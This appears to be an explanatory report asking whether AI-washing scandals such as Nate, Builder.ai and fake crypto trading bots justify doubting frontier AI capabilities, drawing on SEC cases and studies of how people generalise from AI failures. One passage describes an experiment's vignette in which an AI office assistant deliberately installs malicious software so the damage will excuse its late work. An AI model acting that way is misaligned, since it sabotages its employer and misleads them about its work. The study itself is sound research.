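# Whether AI-Washing Scandals Justify Skepticism About Frontier AI Capabilities

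## AI washing, frontier capability and the argument that links them

AI washing is the practice of claiming that a product or company uses artificial intelligence (AI) when it does not, or that it uses better AI than it does. Regulators and journalists have exposed many cases in recent years. Over the same period, a few developers, including OpenAI and Anthropic, have announced a series of advances in their most capable models. Some people argue that if so much of what companies sold as AI was fake, these announcements are probably exaggerated too.

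This report uses "the scandal inference" to mean the step from a scandal over one AI product to the conclusion that all AI is hype. A reader might make it after seeing the viral story, wrong in its main detail, that the software start-up Builder.ai had faked its AI with 700 engineers who did the work by hand. The Pragmatic Engineer, a newsletter whose author at first believed the story, later reported that Builder.ai had built a code generator on top of Anthropic's model Claude and other large language models (systems that learn from huge amounts of text and produce text). The same inference could start from a plainer case, such as the AI trading bots that did not exist, according to a US government complaint of September 2026 described in Legal 500's *Three New SEC Cases Show Continued Scrutiny Of AI-washing Claims* (2026).

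### What counts as AI washing

The term "AI washing" copies "greenwashing", which means overstating how environmentally friendly a product is. VnExpress' *Người dùng dần hoài nghi thiết bị gắn mác AI* (2026) dates its first use to 2017 and credits the AI Now Institute, a research centre at New York University, with a clearer definition from 2019 on. In March 2024, the US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) settled charges against two investment advisers. Its chair, Gary Gensler, said that advisers should not claim to use an AI model when they do not, and the SEC (2024) called this AI washing. Fitzmaurice, in *Companies face hefty penalties for product hype as the SEC toughens up*, quotes the agency's definition from a video: "making false artificial intelligence claims, similar to greenwashing."

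*AI Washing and the Erosion of Digital Legitimacy* (Elsayed, 2026) sorts false claims about AI into six types. One is the fictitious claim, in which a company rebrands software that follows fixed rules as AI-powered. A company may also overstate autonomy by advertising a service as fully automatic when people check or produce the results. It may use words like "intelligent" or "deep learning" without technical detail, add a basic ready-made model that doesn't change the outcome just to justify the AI label, or leave out known failures. The last type, an ethics pledge with no policy, board or audit to back it, matters less here because it concerns a company's conduct more than its technology.

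Many of the milder cases involve household goods. South Korea's Fair Trade Commission opened a consultation on draft guidelines against AI washing in October 2026. The Korea Times' *FTC to collect public opinion on draft guidelines against 'AI washing'* (2026) lists electric heating mats, cat litter boxes, pillows and weight-control shakes among the commission's examples of goods marketed as AI products. The commission worries that buyers take the label as a sign of accuracy and reliability and pay extra for it. A software entrepreneur whom VnExpress interviewed attributes the spread of the practice partly to open-source models and paid access to other firms' models, which have made real AI easy to add to almost anything. This has blurred the line between genuine and oversold applications.

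Some writers use the term more broadly. Dhanorkar (2026), in *Allbirds’ 600% stock surge says a lot about how ‘AI washing’ became*, applies it to companies that oversell the benefits of AI while glossing over the risks. The law firm Torys, in *AI Washing Litigation* (2026), includes exaggeration of what AI does for a company's financial results. These broader definitions are reasonable for their purposes, but they raise questions that the narrow one excludes. For example, a company that accurately describes its excellent model but wrongly promises investors large profits from it may have misled them without misrepresenting its AI.

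Firms can also deceive people by hiding their use of AI. *AI-washing* (2025), an experiment with 401 American participants, distinguished firms that claim to use AI when they don't from firms that deny using AI when they do. Only the false claims of use bear on the argument that scandals justify skepticism about frontier capabilities. Journalists also use "AI washing" to describe employers who blame AI for layoffs made for other reasons, as Small (2026) explains in *50,000 Workers Were Told AI Took Their Jobs. Was It Really ‘AI-Washing’?* That meaning can be set aside here.

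### Frontier models and what they can do

A frontier model is one of the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time. A general-purpose model can draft a contract, translate a poem and write a program, where an older system would have done one job. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) similarly defines frontier AI as particularly capable general-purpose AI. *Frontier AI Safety and Governance 2026* (2026) uses a somewhat broader definition that includes specialized domains and systems built on the models. It explicitly sets no threshold for size or computing power, because the boundary shifts as the technology advances.

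Lawmakers have to define the frontier, because a company must know whether a statute applies to it. California's law covers models trained with more than 10²⁶ arithmetic operations, and requires the California Department of Technology to assess every year whether that definition still identifies the frontier. The FRONTIER Act, a bill in the US House of Representatives, uses the same number, according to the Office of Rep. Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026). In *AI’s Frontier Is Moving. Its Legal Definition Should Too*, Maldonado writes that three US states and the European Union have statutes on the most capable models, and that all of them face the difficulty of covering dangerous models without burdening harmless ones.

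Neither sort of definition establishes how good the models are. If every model in the world were poor, the best of them would still be frontier models, and a count of training operations measures what a developer put in, not how capable the resulting model is. So a person can accept that frontier models exist and still think them feeble. *A Frugal AI Framework for India* (2026) lists, among rival accounts, the view that frontier AI is itself hype, "hypothetical, not real". This deserves a hearing as an opinion about the models, but as a definition it assumes an answer to the disputed question of how good they are, which the first two sorts leave open.

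Capability is what a model can do under stated conditions. "The model can write a working program" is an incomplete claim until someone specifies the kind of program, the tools, the number of attempts and the computing time. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* notes that a system can solve harder problems when it has more computing power while answering. The same model may therefore pass a test under generous conditions and fail it under tight ones, and both results can be reported honestly.

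### Hype about what?

People who call AI "hype" are often complaining about something other than capability, such as a product that isn't useful. A Hanoi businessman told VnExpress that he had bought an AI gaming mouse and an AI air purifier for 30 percent more than the older versions and noticed no difference. His complaint would be valid even if both devices contained a good model, because a purifier may have little for a model to do.

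A model can be capable of a task, in that it succeeds under test conditions, and still be too unreliable for a job in which one error in twenty is too many. The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, as quoted in *AI Safety* on the blog barnoldlaw (2026), says that leading systems had reached gold-medal performance on questions from the International Mathematical Olympiad, a contest for the world's best school-age mathematicians, but still failed at some tasks that look simple. The report calls this pattern "jagged". Someone who sees only part of it may either dismiss the Olympiad result as a fraud or expect a dependable assistant.

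Weiner (2026), a securities lawyer, observes in *Inflated AI claims are under fire* that many disputes are no longer about whether a company has any AI. Investors now ask whether the AI changes the economics of the business, for example by raising revenue or providing an advantage that competitors cannot copy. The same doubt arises for whole economies. Torsten Slok, chief economist of the investment firm Apollo, wrote that "AI is everywhere except in the incoming macroeconomic data". Fortune (2026) compares this with the economist Robert Solow's observation in the 1980s that personal computers had brought little gain in productivity. Slok acknowledged that the gains from AI might come after a slow start. His remark concerns output and spending, so it could be true even if models were very strong but firms had not yet learned to use them.

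Torys expects courts to have trouble distinguishing statements that were misleading when made from expectations that simply did not come true. Much talk about AI consists of such expectations, since developers describe what models will do in a few years as readily as what they do now. A failed prediction about next year's model is a reason to trust the forecaster less, but it doesn't change this year's test results.

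Scholars who define hype tie it to capability in two different ways. *Strategic Polysemy in AI Discourse* (2026) quotes the philosopher Placani, who defines hype as "the misrepresentation and overinflation of AI capabilities and performance". By that definition, a hyped claim is false or at least exaggerated. *Misrepresented Technological Solutions in Imagined Futures* (2024) counts as hype any claim about performance or capability that lacks proper empirical or theoretical support. By this definition, a claim can be hype and still be true, if the company made it without evidence and happened to be right. A large part of the argument about frontier models concerns this difference between a claim that nobody has shown to be true and a claim that is false.

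### The scandal inference, premise by premise

Written out, the reader's reasoning has three premises and a conclusion.

1. Many products sold as AI were fake or exaggerated.
2. Frontier developers are relevantly like the companies behind those products.
3. Belief in frontier capabilities rests on those developers' word.
4. So people should disbelieve claims about frontier capabilities.

Few people who hold the view would state it so formally, but leaving out any line changes the conclusion. Suppose that many used-car dealers in a town wind back the mileage on their cars. A buyer has good reason to distrust the mileage on a car if its dealer seems much like the others and only the dealer's word supports the figure. If the dealer runs a quite different sort of business, the town's bad record is weaker evidence against the figure. And if an independent mechanic has examined the car, the buyer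 can rely on the mechanic's report without deciding whether dealers are honest.

The premise that many products are fake is a claim about how common AI washing is, and the evidence for it is mixed. An allegation in a lawsuit is weaker than a regulator's finding, and even the two advisers in the 2024 SEC case settled without admitting or denying the SEC's findings. "Many" is also vague, since it could mean a large number of products or a large share of them. Drawing conclusions about other companies requires something closer to a share.

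The premise about likeness depends on the word "relevantly". Frontier developers plainly resemble the exposed companies in wanting investment and customers, which impressive claims help them to get. Elsayed points to another possible resemblance, which is that outsiders find technical claims hard to verify, so a seller knows far more than a buyer. The premise holds only if these likenesses are the ones that produced the false claims, and if no difference in the product, or in how outsiders can examine it, would make the same sort of falsehood much harder to keep up.

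The remaining premise, about where the evidence comes from, would be true if everything known about frontier models were self-reported. A self-reported result is one that a company measures and publishes about its own product. An independent evaluation is a test that another body designs, runs and scores. Dhanorkar argues that a general lack of third-party verification makes AI washing "trivially easy", and that AI audits vary so much in rigour that one auditor may run extensive tests while another accepts the company's explanations. He is discussing disclosures by businesses in general, so his argument does not by itself establish who has tested frontier models or how well.

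### Four conclusions of rising strength

The conclusion as it stands, that people should disbelieve claims about frontier capabilities, is ambiguous. "Disbelieve" may mean declining to rely on a claim, or it may mean believing that the claim is false. And "AI is hype" is looser still. At least four different conclusions go under that phrase, here in order of how much they assert:

1. Be wary of products labelled AI.
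2. Discount unaudited claims by frontier developers.
3. Frontier models are much weaker than reported.
4. There is no real capability.

The advice that shoppers and investors should be wary of AI labels rests only on the premise that many products sold as AI were fake or exaggerated. Someone can follow it when considering an AI pillow or trading bot without having any opinion about frontier models.

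Discounting developers' unaudited claims goes further, because it applies to the companies that build frontier models. Under this rule, a result that only the developer has checked counts as weaker evidence than one that others have checked. The rule makes no claim about the models themselves. It also leaves open how much weaker the evidence is, so two people who accept it may disagree widely, with one lowering a reported score slightly and the other ignoring it.

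The claim that frontier models are much weaker than reported is a different kind of claim, an empirical one that test results can support or refute. For it to be true, the gaps between reported and actual performance must be large enough to change one's picture of what the models can do. If a developer reports that a model solves 90 percent of a set of problems and an outside tester finds 87 percent, the developer has overstated the result, but the test has confirmed most of it. In the used-car case, the equivalent claim is that the car has done twice the mileage shown on the dial.

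Anyone who claims that frontier models have no real capability has to explain how they produce essays, programs and answers to exam questions, whether by hidden workers, staged demonstrations, memorised answers or some other means. A single strong result, properly checked, would also weaken this claim more than it would weaken other skeptical views.

Public debate tends to lose these gradations. Casey Newton's *The phony comforts of AI skepticism*, published in Platformer in late 2024, divided opinion into those who say that AI is fake and those who say that it is real and dangerous. *Who and What comprise AI Skepticism?* (Willison, 2024) records that Benjamin Riley called this division misleading and proposed at least nine groups of skeptics. Karpf's *Weighing in on Casey Newton's "AI is fake and sucks" debate* argued that the technology is real and the hype around it is manufactured, a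 position that fits neither of Newton's groups. Someone who holds this view can refuse to take a developer's press release on trust and still accept the findings of an outside test.

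## What the exposed companies had actually faked

"Fake AI" covers several falsehoods. Some of the exposed companies had no product at all. Others used people to do work that software was supposed to do, ran a working business but claimed more AI than it had, or had real AI but false business figures. This matters because a missing product and an inflated sales figure are different sorts of evidence about whether AI works. Several of the cases are still allegations, some companies settled without admitting anything, and in two of the cases below a court sent the man in charge to prison.

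### Products that did not exist

On September 29, 2026, the SEC filed complaints against two groups of companies, Cryptoaiml and TSAI Pro, which it thinks unidentified people overseas were running. Cryptoaiml operated from about August 2024 to March 2025. Ballard Spahr's *SEC Charges WhatsApp-Driven Crypto Fraud Schemes Totaling Over $15 Million* (2026), a law firm's account of the complaints, describes how its operators set up WhatsApp groups and posed there as real finance professionals, including the president of the trading firm Citadel Securities. They offered trading tips that they claimed were AI-generated and 98 percent accurate. Investors then opened accounts on a platform that displayed live prices and growing balances, but the SEC alleges that no trading ever took place. When investors tried to withdraw their profits, the operators said their accounts were frozen and demanded a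 fee to unlock them. The scheme took more than $12.5 million from over 300 investors.

TSAI Pro offered AI trading bots for rent between September 2024 and March 2025. The SEC alleges that the bots did not exist and that the company promised guaranteed profits from them, plus further earnings to anyone who recruited other investors (Newsfile, 2026). Ballard Spahr reports that roughly 1,715 people lost about $2.8 million in total.

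Both complaints are untested allegations, but they describe a familiar kind of fraud. In December 2025 the SEC's *Complaint and Jury Trial Demand* (2025) described supposedly AI-generated tips that led investors to sham crypto platforms, run by companies with names such as AI Wealth. The courts have already ruled on an older scheme, PGI Global. Nisli, writing for the Berkeley Technology Law Journal, recounts how its founder, Ramil Palafox, sold memberships in 2020 and 2021 by promoting an AI-powered trading platform that did not exist. He raised about $198 million, paid earlier investors with later investors' money and spent more than $57 million on himself. A federal court sentenced him to 20 years in prison in February 2026.

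These operators faked more than AI. The people behind Cryptoaiml and TSAI Pro forged regulatory filings, and Cryptoaiml's operators also invented a trading platform and customer testimonials. None of the accounts of these schemes mentions a real model, frontier or otherwise. The cases are good evidence that the word "AI" attracts investors' money, but very poor evidence about what AI can do, because there was no system that could have performed worse than claimed.

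### People doing work sold as automated

Nate, a New York start-up, comes closest to the popular picture of fake AI. Albert Saniger founded it in 2018 to build an app that would let users buy from any online store with a single tap. The app was supposed to choose the size, fill in the address and payment details, and confirm the order. The SEC's *Complaint* (2025) against Saniger covers statements from the spring of 2019 to December 2022. In an early presentation to investors, he described Nate as "able to transact online without human intervention."

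In February 2020, an employee of one investment fund asked Saniger how often a human had to step in. He answered that the automation succeeded in 93 to 97 percent of cases, and in more than 99 percent on the sites that mattered most to Nate's customers. The SEC alleges that contract workers, mainly in the Philippines, were completing virtually every order by hand at the time. Within five weeks, two funds had invested $4 million each. A second round in 2021 raised about $34 million, for a total of over $42 million. In June 2021, as that round closed, a Nate employee messaged Saniger that the automation rate was "essentially zero."

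According to the SEC, Saniger had engineers stand by during demonstrations to make sure that test purchases went through, and gave them a list of potential investors' email addresses so that workers could rush any orders those people placed later. The U.S. Attorney's Office, Southern District of New York, alleges in *Tech CEO Charged In Artificial Intelligence Investment Fraud Scheme* that he restricted access to the internal dashboard showing the automation rate and told staff that the figures were a trade secret. An investor who tried the app would therefore have seen a purchase succeed without learning whether a person or software had made it. At least one investor did try the app before investing.

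Nate did try to build the technology. Prosecutors acknowledge that Saniger bought AI from another company and hired data scientists to develop it, but allege that it could never complete purchases consistently. In the autumn of 2021 Nate added bots, simple programs that worked only on websites engineers had trained them for. Saniger had dismissed such bots in his presentation because they crashed whenever a shop changed its pages. Engadget's *Tech founder charged with fraud for 'AI'* quotes 2022 press reporting whose sources estimated that Nate handled 60 to 100 percent of its transactions manually in 2021. The lower figure may come from the months after Nate added the bots, which would make it compatible with an automation rate near zero in June.

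Nate's fundraising stalled after The Information, a technology news site, questioned its use of AI in a June 2022 article, and the company dissolved in January 2023. The SEC and federal prosecutors both charged Saniger in April 2025. He has pleaded not guilty, according to *The First Real Test*, a review of these cases by the law firm Quinn Emanuel, and the court set a status conference for November 5, 2026. The firm describes the case as the first about AI disclosures to head toward trial instead of a settlement. The allegations are detailed and quote internal company messages, but no court has ruled on them yet.

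Nate allegedly faked the success of its own shopping software, and the charges do not connect the company with any frontier model. Investors in the second round had paid by June 2021, more than a year before OpenAI released ChatGPT. Someone who cites the case as evidence about the models of 2026 is relying on a small company's failure to automate online checkout some five years earlier.

### Real businesses that overstated their AI

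Delphia and Global Predictions, the two investment advisers that settled with the SEC in March 2024, were real businesses that exaggerated their claims about AI. Delphia said it used machine learning to "predict which companies and trends are about to make it big." Global Predictions called itself the "first regulated AI financial advisor" and advertised AI-driven forecasts. The SEC found these statements false and misleading. Delphia paid a penalty of $225,000, and Global Predictions paid $175,000.

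Two law firms describe what was wrong in slightly different terms. Quinn Emanuel writes that the SEC accused the companies of marketing AI-driven investment capabilities they did not possess. Gesmer Updegrove writes more narrowly, in *SEC Warns AI Companies Over Misleading Disclosures* (2026), that certain statements did not match the companies' actual capabilities or practices, which would leave room for some real AI at both. Neither account mentions a frontier model, and Delphia claimed to use machine learning to pick investments, a much older and more general technique than the large language models behind ChatGPT.

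Kubient, an advertising-technology company, is a more serious case. Its main product, KAI, was supposed to be AI software that detected when programs, not people, were viewing online advertisements. In its stock market listing documents, the company claimed that KAI had processed hundreds of millions of rows of data and prevented about 300 percent more fraud than competing products. The SEC alleges that Kubient had no data to support these claims. Of the cases here, Kubient's is the most like a fabricated test score, because it involved a named system, a number and a comparison with rivals. However, KAI was a specialized fraud detector, and Quinn Emanuel's account does not link it to a frontier developer.

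Prosecutors separately charged Kubient's former chief executive, who pleaded guilty and was sentenced to one year and one day. They described the scheme as accounting fraud, so his conviction was not a ruling on how well KAI worked. US law treats a false statement about AI like any other false statement to investors. For that reason, Quinn Emanuel groups these cases with Theranos and its blood tests and with Nikola, the truck maker whose promotional video showed a prototype rolling downhill under gravity.

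Some accusations of overstatement come from people with a financial stake in being believed. In early 2024 a short seller, an investor who profits when a share price falls, accused the data engineering firm Innodata of exaggerating the role of AI in its business. Weiner recounts that the share price fell by 30 percent and a class action followed, but adds that Innodata clearly does operate in the AI industry. Innodata may still have exaggerated how large a role AI played, but the fall in its share price does not confirm that.

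### Real AI, false business figures

GenesisAI, which settled with the SEC in August 2026, ran a marketplace where companies could offer their AI models to customers. From December 2019 to December 2024, it raised more than $5.3 million from over 4,000 people, most of them small investors. The SEC's *Complaint for Injunctive and Other Relief* (2026) concerns what the company and its co-founder, Archil Cheishvili, told them about the business. A chart from December 2019 projected revenue of $250 million for 2024. Actual revenue that year was about $40,000, mostly from a bulk email tool.

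Cheishvili set the company's stated valuation himself, and it rose from $7.5 million in 2019 to $204 million in 2022 although the company had no significant revenue. The 25 "partnerships" were non-binding memoranda, and the waiting list of customers did not exist. The company also publicized its number of registered users, but it counted anyone who had filled in a form with a name, affiliation and email address.

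GenesisAI's marketplace opened in May 2022 with about 35 models. The SEC alleges that it was never commercially viable, but does not allege that the models failed to work. The complaint does not name the models, so it gives no reason to think that any of them was a frontier model. The SEC accused the defendants of negligence, not deliberate deceit. The SEC's *GenesisAI Corp. and Archil Cheishvili* (2026) records that they settled without admitting the allegations, and that Cheishvili agreed to return $50,000 with interest and pay a $50,000 penalty. Legal 500 groups the case with Cryptoaiml and TSAI Pro as a false claim about AI. But GenesisAI misdescribed the demand for the AI, so it barely qualifies as AI washing if the term means misdescribing the AI itself.

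More cases of this kind may follow. David Woodcock, the SEC's enforcement director, told Reuters in October 2026 that the agency was monitoring what AI companies disclose. Investors were then worried about circular deals, such as when a technology company invests in a start-up that spends much of the money on the investor's cloud services. Gesmer Updegrove expects future enforcement to concern the finances of companies that do have AI, but the firm accuses no particular company of misconduct and notes that circular deals are not improper in themselves.

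### Builder.ai and the 700 engineers

Builder.ai, a London company that built apps and websites for small businesses, is probably the best-known supposed fake. Microsoft had backed it, and investors valued it at $1.5 billion at its peak. When it went bankrupt in 2025, Mashable, India's Business Standard and other outlets reported that its AI had really been hundreds of engineers in India, 700 in most versions. The Financial Times traced this claim to a post on X by a self-described crypto enthusiast with no history of reporting. A finance writer, Linas Beliūnas, passed it on to more than 500,000 LinkedIn followers, and many publications picked it up.

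Gergely Orosz interviewed engineers who had worked at the company, then corrected his own report of the story on June 12, 2025, in *The Pulse #137*, an issue of his newsletter The Pragmatic Engineer. He had not seen any other publication retract the claim by then.

The former staff described two separate operations, one of which was Natasha, Builder.ai's name for its AI products. In 2021 the company presented Natasha as an assistant that worked with a "network of geeks", so it was open about the people involved. In December 2023 it announced a code generator under the same name, built by a team of about 15 engineers. As The Pragmatic Engineer describes it, the system passed a planned feature to a large language model, which worked out the steps. The system then wrote tests, generated the code and submitted it only if it passed. The team used OpenAI's GPT alongside Claude, and when new models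 came out, it compared them on its own set of coding problems.

The other operation was ordinary software development. Builder.ai used between 500 and 1,000 outsourced programmers in India, Vietnam, Romania, Ukraine, Poland and elsewhere to work on apps for clients. It had more than 500 of these apps in progress in 2024. Orosz thinks the figure of 700 probably came from this workforce.

He also argues that the alleged fraud would have made little sense by 2024. A programmer would need perhaps 10 to 30 minutes to answer a request, and no customer would mistake that for a machine. If the company had pressed its programmers to answer within three minutes, they would have used a language model themselves. Faking the AI with people would have been slower and more expensive than renting a language model. Nate probably couldn't have rented one that did the job in 2020, which is one reason to be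 careful about judging a newer company by an older one's case.

Orosz's sources had a stake in the story because they feared it would damage their careers, and their view that Natasha was about as capable as rival coding products is only an opinion. A demonstration video from April 2024 doesn't settle the matter, because it cuts away while the code is being generated. Former engineers told Orosz that the system ran for a few minutes during the gap. Still, the sources' account is specific about the design, the size of the team and the models, and it explains where the 700 came from. I give it more weight than the viral version, which rested on one anonymous-looking post.

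Builder.ai also faced an allegation of fraud unrelated to whether its AI worked. According to the Financial Times, as quoted by Orosz, provisional accounts cut the company's estimated revenue for 2024 from $220 million to around $55 million, and its sales for 2023 from $180 million to roughly $45 million. Bloomberg's *Builder.ai Faked Deals With VerSe to Inflate Sales, Sources Say* (2025) reported that the company and VerSe Innovation, an Indian social-media business, had billed each other for roughly equal amounts between 2021 and 2024. This practice, known as round-tripping, makes sales look larger without bringing in any money overall. The reporting relies on documents and unnamed people, so these remain allegations. If they are correct, Builder.ai belongs with GenesisAI rather than Nate. It is also the only company here whose product is known to have contained frontier developers' models,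 and its former engineers say that part of the product worked.

The mistaken version continued to circulate after the correction. *Builder.ai Collapses After Falsely Claiming AI Capabilities, Leading to Bankruptcy*, an entry in the OECD's database of AI incidents, has an AI-generated summary stating that the company relied on human labour "instead of AI." The OECD cautions that such entries do not represent its official views. The entry also lists Chinese news articles from September 2025, almost three months after Orosz's correction, with headlines about 700 Indian programmers posing as AI. Another listed article, which summarizes a New York Times report, attributes the collapse to exaggerated sales. A count of fake AI cases based on the database's summaries would therefore include Builder.ai.

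### Why counts of cases are not rates of fraud

Weiner, citing the consulting firm Secretariat, reports 51 AI-related securities class actions in the five years before April 2026. A large majority included allegations that a company had overstated or misrepresented its AI capabilities. Quinn Emanuel cites a separate count by Cornerstone Research of 7 such suits in 2023, 15 in 2024 and 16 in 2025. Legal 500 reports that the annual number has kept rising in 2026.

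These figures show that accusations have become more common, but calculating a rate of fraud would also require the number of companies that make claims about AI, which none of these sources provides. If three times as many companies advertised AI in 2025 as in 2023, the rise from 7 suits to 16 would mean that such companies had become less likely to be sued. Some class actions are also more about revenue forecasts or disappointing results than the technology, so even a successful suit may not expose fake AI.

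The counts may also miss many cases. Nisli points out that private start-ups don't have to submit their fundraising materials to the SEC for routine review, so a fraud can go unnoticed until an investor or whistleblower comes forward. Saniger allegedly misled investors for about three years before a journalist's article cast doubt on Nate. The evidence therefore supports the first premise of the scandal inference as a claim about how many products were fake or exaggerated, but not about what share were. That share could be higher or lower than the headlines suggest.

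The number of AI-washing cases depends on who classifies them. According to Legal 500, the SEC brought no actions focused on AI claims in the first half of 2026. Yet in May of that year the SEC (2026) charged Nathan Fuller, a Texas resident who had allegedly raised about $12.3 million from some 150 investors, in part by promising that AI-based bots would trade crypto assets for them. One lawyer might classify that case as AI washing and another as crypto fraud. Counting Fuller and leaving out GenesisAI would be at least as defensible as doing the reverse.

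## How news of fake AI affects belief in AI generally

Officials who pursue AI fraud argue that it harms honest developers as well as the people it cheats. When the U.S. Attorney's Office for the Southern District of New York charged Nate's founder in April 2025, its acting head, Matthew Podolsky, said that such deception "makes investors skeptical of real breakthroughs", takes capital away from legitimate start-ups and slows the progress of AI.

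A year later the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which protects American consumers from deceptive business practices, made a similar point to a Senate committee. Its *Testimony of the Federal Trade Commission* (2026) says that confidence in new products is "critical to foster broad adoption" and that the agency encourages growth in AI by targeting "bad actors who undermine innovation through deception." The testimony does not explicitly say that fraud makes people doubt real AI, but that is a natural reading.

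Neither agency cited evidence, and the argument suits both because it presents law enforcement as good for the industry. In the same passage, the FTC says it withdrew a 2024 order against Rytr, an AI writing service, partly to reassure AI companies that it would not burden lawful innovation. The argument could still be correct, but Podolsky was talking about investors and the FTC about adoption of new products, so neither claimed that fraud changes what the public thinks frontier models can do.

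Fraud has the effect officials describe only if people who hear about one company lower their opinion of others. Researchers call this a spillover, a change in belief about a whole category caused by news about one member. They can test for it by giving people different stories about one member and then asking about the rest. Several teams have done this with AI, but mostly with stories about AI that made mistakes or behaved badly, rather than companies that lied about their AI.

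### From one algorithm to another

*Algorithmic Transference*, by Longoni, Cian and Kyung, reports 13 studies with 3,724 participants. All were preregistered, meaning the researchers committed to their methods and analysis before collecting data. In a typical study, participants read a news article about a mistake in handling government benefits. Half read that an algorithm had made the mistake, and half that a person had. They then rated, on a scale from 1 to 7, how likely another algorithm, or another person, was to make mistakes in similar work elsewhere.

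In one study, a nationally representative sample of 300 Americans read about British welfare claimants who went hungry because either an algorithm or a human had miscalculated their payments. They then answered a question about Social Security calculations in Arkansas. People who had read about an algorithm gave the Arkansas algorithm an average rating of 4.81, while people who had read about a human gave the Arkansas human 4.30. The effect size, the difference divided by the typical spread of the answers, was 0.35. This means a randomly chosen person from the algorithm group would give the higher rating about 60 percent of the time, compared with 50 percent if there were no effect.

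Expertise made little difference. Longoni and colleagues found a gap of about the same size among 202 people who worked or had trained in computing and technology. In another study, 502 participants took a 16-question test on AI and algorithms, and high scorers generalized as much as low scorers.

The researchers attribute this to people seeing algorithms as more alike than humans are. In the study with the knowledge test, participants rated algorithms 5.60 out of 7 for similarity to one another and rated people 4.46. This difference in perceived similarity statistically accounted for about 0.48 points of the 0.67-point gap between algorithms and people.

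A further study of 403 people tested the explanation more directly. Some participants read an extra note explaining that states hire different contractors and that the resulting algorithms have very little in common. With the note, the ratings for algorithms and people were almost the same, at 4.64 and 4.45. Without it, they were 5.28 and 4.39. The note also said that it would be hard to put these algorithms in one group, so some participants may simply have given the answer it suggested. Still, the result makes it less likely that participants were just expressing a general dislike of algorithms, since the note should not have changed that.

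These studies have two limitations as evidence about AI washing. Every participant read about a failure, so the studies show that people generalize more from an algorithm's failure than from a person's, but not how much the article changed anyone's opinion of algorithms. The second algorithm also did nearly the same job as the first, and suspecting one benefits calculator because another failed is a much smaller step than concluding that a language model can't write a working program.

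The second experiment in *The AI Double Standard* (Manoli, Pauketat and Anthis, 2025) avoided both limitations, although it measured moral judgment instead of accuracy. Participants read about an office assistant, either an AI or a human, that deliberately installed malicious software on company equipment so that the damage would excuse its late work. In a comparison version, the assistant installed ordinary software and nothing went wrong. Participants then rated how likely the assistant and others like it were to do various immoral things, again on a scale from 1 to 7.

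In the first experiment, 720 people rated assistants of the same kind as the one that misbehaved. Misconduct by one chatbot raised the immorality rating of chatbot assistants from 2.74 to 3.93, and misconduct by one human raised the rating of human assistants from 2.67 to 3.49. The difference between these increases was not statistically significant. In the second experiment, with 684 people, the assistant was named Ezal and the questions were about AIs and humans in general. The rating for AIs rose from 2.51 to 3.61, while the rating for humans barely changed, from 4.05 to 4.15.

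People judged AIs in general by the conduct of one AI, but did not do the same with humans. Despite this double standard in how much opinions changed, participants who had read about the AI saboteur still thought AIs in general were less likely to behave immorally than other participants thought humans were. Manoli and colleagues suggest that people see AIs as more alike and have less settled expectations of them, but they did not test this explanation.

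This kind of spillover also probably wouldn't make anyone think AI is fake. An assistant has to be fairly capable to sabotage a computer to create an excuse for itself, so a reader who concludes from the story that AIs are devious has moved away from thinking they are all hype.

### Easy mistakes and hard successes

*Human Learning about AI* (Dreyfuss and Raux, 2025) studies what people think AI can do, starting from how people judge one another. Suppose a strong student gets an easy sum wrong 2 percent of the time and a weak student 20 percent of the time. A wrong answer is then ten times as likely from the weak student, so a teacher learns a lot from it. On a very hard problem, which the strong student gets wrong 70 percent of the time and the weak one 90 percent, the teacher learns almost nothing from a wrong answer, but a correct answer is good evidence of ability.

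This reasoning works for people because problems that one person finds easy are usually easy for others, but it can go wrong for AI. Dreyfuss and Raux gave 414 multiple-choice problems from an international school mathematics test to ChatGPT 3.5, an early version of OpenAI's chatbot. It answered 82 percent correctly, compared with 67 percent for the average person in their sample. However, its success on a problem was unrelated to how difficult people had found it, and it did worse than people on the problems they found easy.

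The researchers then asked 911 people to predict ChatGPT's performance and 222 to predict a randomly chosen human's. Participants, who were paid for accuracy, predicted the result on one problem, learned the result on a different problem, and then revised their prediction. Those predicting ChatGPT's answers expected it to struggle with problems that people find hard. They relied on human difficulty about half as much as those predicting a human's answers, but they should not have relied on it at all. They also lowered their predictions most after ChatGPT failed an easy problem and raised them most after it solved a hard one.

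A field experiment with 905 current or expecting parents found a similar pattern using Dewey, a chatbot that gives advice on pregnancy and raising children. All the participants saw real conversations in which Dewey had given a useless answer, but some saw mistakes a reasonable person might make, while others saw less reasonable ones. For example, if a parent asks which car seat to buy, a chatbot might make a reasonable mistake by explaining where in the car to install it, or a less reasonable one by recommending a brand of baby food. Other parents had rated the two kinds of answer as equally useless. Most of Dewey's answers were very useful.

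Participants' belief in the performance of the chatbot Dewey fell 80 percent more after unreasonable mistakes than after reasonable ones, and their trust fell 75 percent more. At the end, 39 percent of those who had seen unreasonable mistakes chose to receive a link to the chatbot, compared with 49 percent of the others. Roughly 6 people in the first group (1.3 percent) and 15 in the second (3.3 percent) went on to use it.

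These findings suggest how a case like Nate's could lower someone's opinion of frontier models even if they don't confuse Nate with the companies that build those models. Buying shoes online is easy for people, so someone who hears that a company's AI could not do it may decide that AI must be hopeless at mathematics or law. This is an extrapolation, since Dreyfuss and Raux showed participants a system's actual answers and did not tell them about a fraud.

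The inference also seems to have limits. Dreyfuss and Raux discuss a separate study by Vafa and colleagues, in which people who saw how well a language model did mathematics drew conclusions about its ability in physics but not in literature. If people see shopping and mathematics as unrelated skills, Nate's failure may not have changed their view of how well AI models do mathematics.

The same habit can make people believe too much in AI after an impressive demonstration. In another experiment, 117 people chose 60 times whether to give a mathematics problem to a human or an AI, and saw the result each time. The AI solved 66 percent of both the easy and the hard problems. Humans solved 78 percent of the easy ones and 23 percent of the hard ones, so the best policy was to use the AI only for the hard problems. When the AI had a name and appeared to type its answers, 34 percent of participants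 ended up choosing it for both sets, compared with 15 percent when the researchers presented it as a plain "black box". People who had seen the AI beat humans on hard problems apparently assumed it would also beat them on easy ones.

### When the company is at fault

In a case of AI washing, a person or company has usually lied, and the AI may not even exist. Who gets the blame seems to affect how far the damage spreads. In an additional study with 299 participants, Longoni and colleagues blamed the same error in calculating unemployment benefits on an algorithm, a person or a brand. Participants then rated how likely another algorithm, person or brand was to make such errors. The average ratings were 5.14 for algorithms, 4.46 for people and 4.21 for brands. Participants mostly thought humans had made the brand's decisions, which fits the idea that people generalize less when they blame a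 human.

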